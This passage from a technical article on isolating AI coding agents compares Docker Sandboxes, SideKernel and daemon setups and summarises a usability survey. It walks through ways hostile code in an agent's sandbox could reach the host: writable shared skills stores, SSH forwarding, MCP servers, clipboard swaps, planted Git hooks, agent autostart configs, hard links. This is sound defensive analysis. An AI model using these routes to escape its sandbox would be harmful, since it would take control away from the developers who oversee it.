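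Some agents also receive a shared skills store, a host folder of instructions and scripts for use in later tasks. Docker now mounts it read-only by default, but users can allow writing, and existing sandboxes keep their old settings until someone recreates them. Hostile code in a sandbox that can write to the store can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later runs. Docker therefore treats all sandboxes that share the store as one trust boundary. It is safer to run an unfamiliar project in a sandbox without the store.

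Docker also forwards the host's SSH agent by default, so hostile code can log in as the user to other machines that the network policy permits. If one of those machines runs Docker and the user may control its daemon, the hostile code can control that daemon too. A user whose AI agent does not need to push code or log in to other machines can turn forwarding off.

Local MCP servers run on the host, so one that lets the agent start containers could restore the access that the private daemon was meant to remove. Docker advises users to treat these servers as trusted parts of the host.

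Sandboxes are also exposed through their network connections, which go through a proxy on the host that allows only listed destinations. Sandboxes cannot contact one another directly. But the default list includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models, and users should remove any they don't need. The proxy also adds credentials to requests, and this function had a flaw until version 0.55.0.

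A process in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard but cannot read what is already there. It could swap a command the developer has copied for a malicious one, so Docker recommends checking the clipboard before pasting if untrusted code has run.

### How host tools run files from a live workspace

Suppose the agent that is fixing the web application has a direct mount, and one of the packages it installs is malicious. The package cannot leave the microVM, but it can add a Git hook to the project folder. When the developer later commits the work from an ordinary terminal, Git on the host runs the hook with the developer's rights. If the developer belongs to the `docker` group, the hook can use the host's Docker socket to become root.

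Other tools on the host can run files from the workspace in the same way. Configuration files for Claude Code and Codex can define commands that start automatically, so a developer who later opens the project with an agent outside the sandbox may run the attacker's code. If the attacker changes a file that an automated build system runs, it runs on a different machine when the developer pushes the project, possibly with access to deployment passwords.

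Environment files in Docker Sandboxes also carry this risk because they can contain setup commands that run on the host with the user's privileges. The program shows these commands and asks for approval before running them, which helps only if the user reads them.

Hard links can extend the damage beyond the workspace. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so if a project file also has a name in another folder, the agent's edits appear in both places. Docker's file rules do not prevent this because they check the path in the workspace. Some package managers, such as pnpm, can hard-link project files to a store that several projects share, so a change in one project could affect the others.

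Clone mode prevents most of these attacks because the agent edits only its private clone. The sandbox exposes the clone to the host as a Git remote. When the developer fetches from it, Git copies the agent's commits but not its hooks or local Git settings, and doesn't change the developer's own files until a merge.

The agent can still read any passwords in the repository folder, even in files that Git ignores. A merge also brings the agent's build files and tests onto the host, where they run when the developer builds or tests the project. The developer can reduce this risk by running the tests in the sandbox and reading changes to build files before merging. Clone mode gives the developer a convenient point for that review, whereas with a direct mount the agent edits the host's files before anyone has looked at the changes.

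### Usability of microVM sandboxes on the Mac

A safe design doesn't help developers who find it too awkward to use. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 currently used a sandbox, and 35 had never used one. Most of those without one had never considered it. The 33 current and former users most often complained about network ports, having to set up their tools again, and sharing files with the host.

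Prasakis recruited these people through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university, and describes the results as informal. A third of them worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may be even lower.

SideKernel is Prasakis's own microVM sandbox for Macs, designed around these complaints. Prasakis compared it with four others in 23 tests of whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do something, such as open a port while running:

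| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Network (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis chose the tests and also developed one of the products, so the tie for first place means little. The tests measured features, not security, and none checked whether an agent could run Docker inside the sandbox. The individual results are more useful. For example, none of the five sandboxes notified programs inside it when a file changed on the host, which development servers that reload automatically depend on.

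Several features that make SideKernel convenient also weaken its isolation. It mounts the current folder with write access because users of a coding agent expect it, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything there. It also makes every port that opens in the sandbox available on the Mac, so hostile code could offer a fake service to programs on the host. With Docker Sandboxes, the user must run a command on the host to open a port, which is slightly more work but leaves the decision to the user.

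This trade-off is reasonable for a developer who would otherwise run the agent with no sandbox. An organisation that runs code from strangers should choose clone mode or no workspace, and can automate the extra steps.

### What each option leaves within reach

The table below assumes that hostile code can send the daemon any request but has no unpatched flaw in the kernel or hypervisor to exploit.

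| Daemon behind the agent's socket | What full control of the socket gives | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The host's ordinary daemon, with the agent in gVisor or Kata | Root on the host | Slow file access in gVisor, or a virtual machine for the agent's container |
| Ordinary daemon with user-namespace remapping | Root on the host, because the caller can opt out | Problems with file ownership in mounted folders |
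| Rootless daemon in the developer's account | The developer's files and keys, and the host's network since Engine 29.5 | Slower network, no AppArmor, resource limits that need configuration |
| Rootless daemon in its own account | That account's files, files open to all users, and the host's network since Engine 29.5 | The same, plus arranging access to the project |
| Daemon on a separate machine or in a virtual machine | Root on that machine, with its credentials, network access and shared folders | Another machine to maintain, and project files to copy |
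| Private daemon in a microVM, live workspace | Root in the microVM, write access to files that host tools may run, and any connected host services | Separate images for each sandbox, and a review before using the files on the host |
| Private daemon in a microVM, clone mode | Root in the microVM, read access to the whole repository folder, and any connected host services | Separate images, and changes to fetch and merge by hand |
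| Private daemon in a microVM, no workspace | Root in the microVM and any connected host services | Separate images, and project files to copy in and out |
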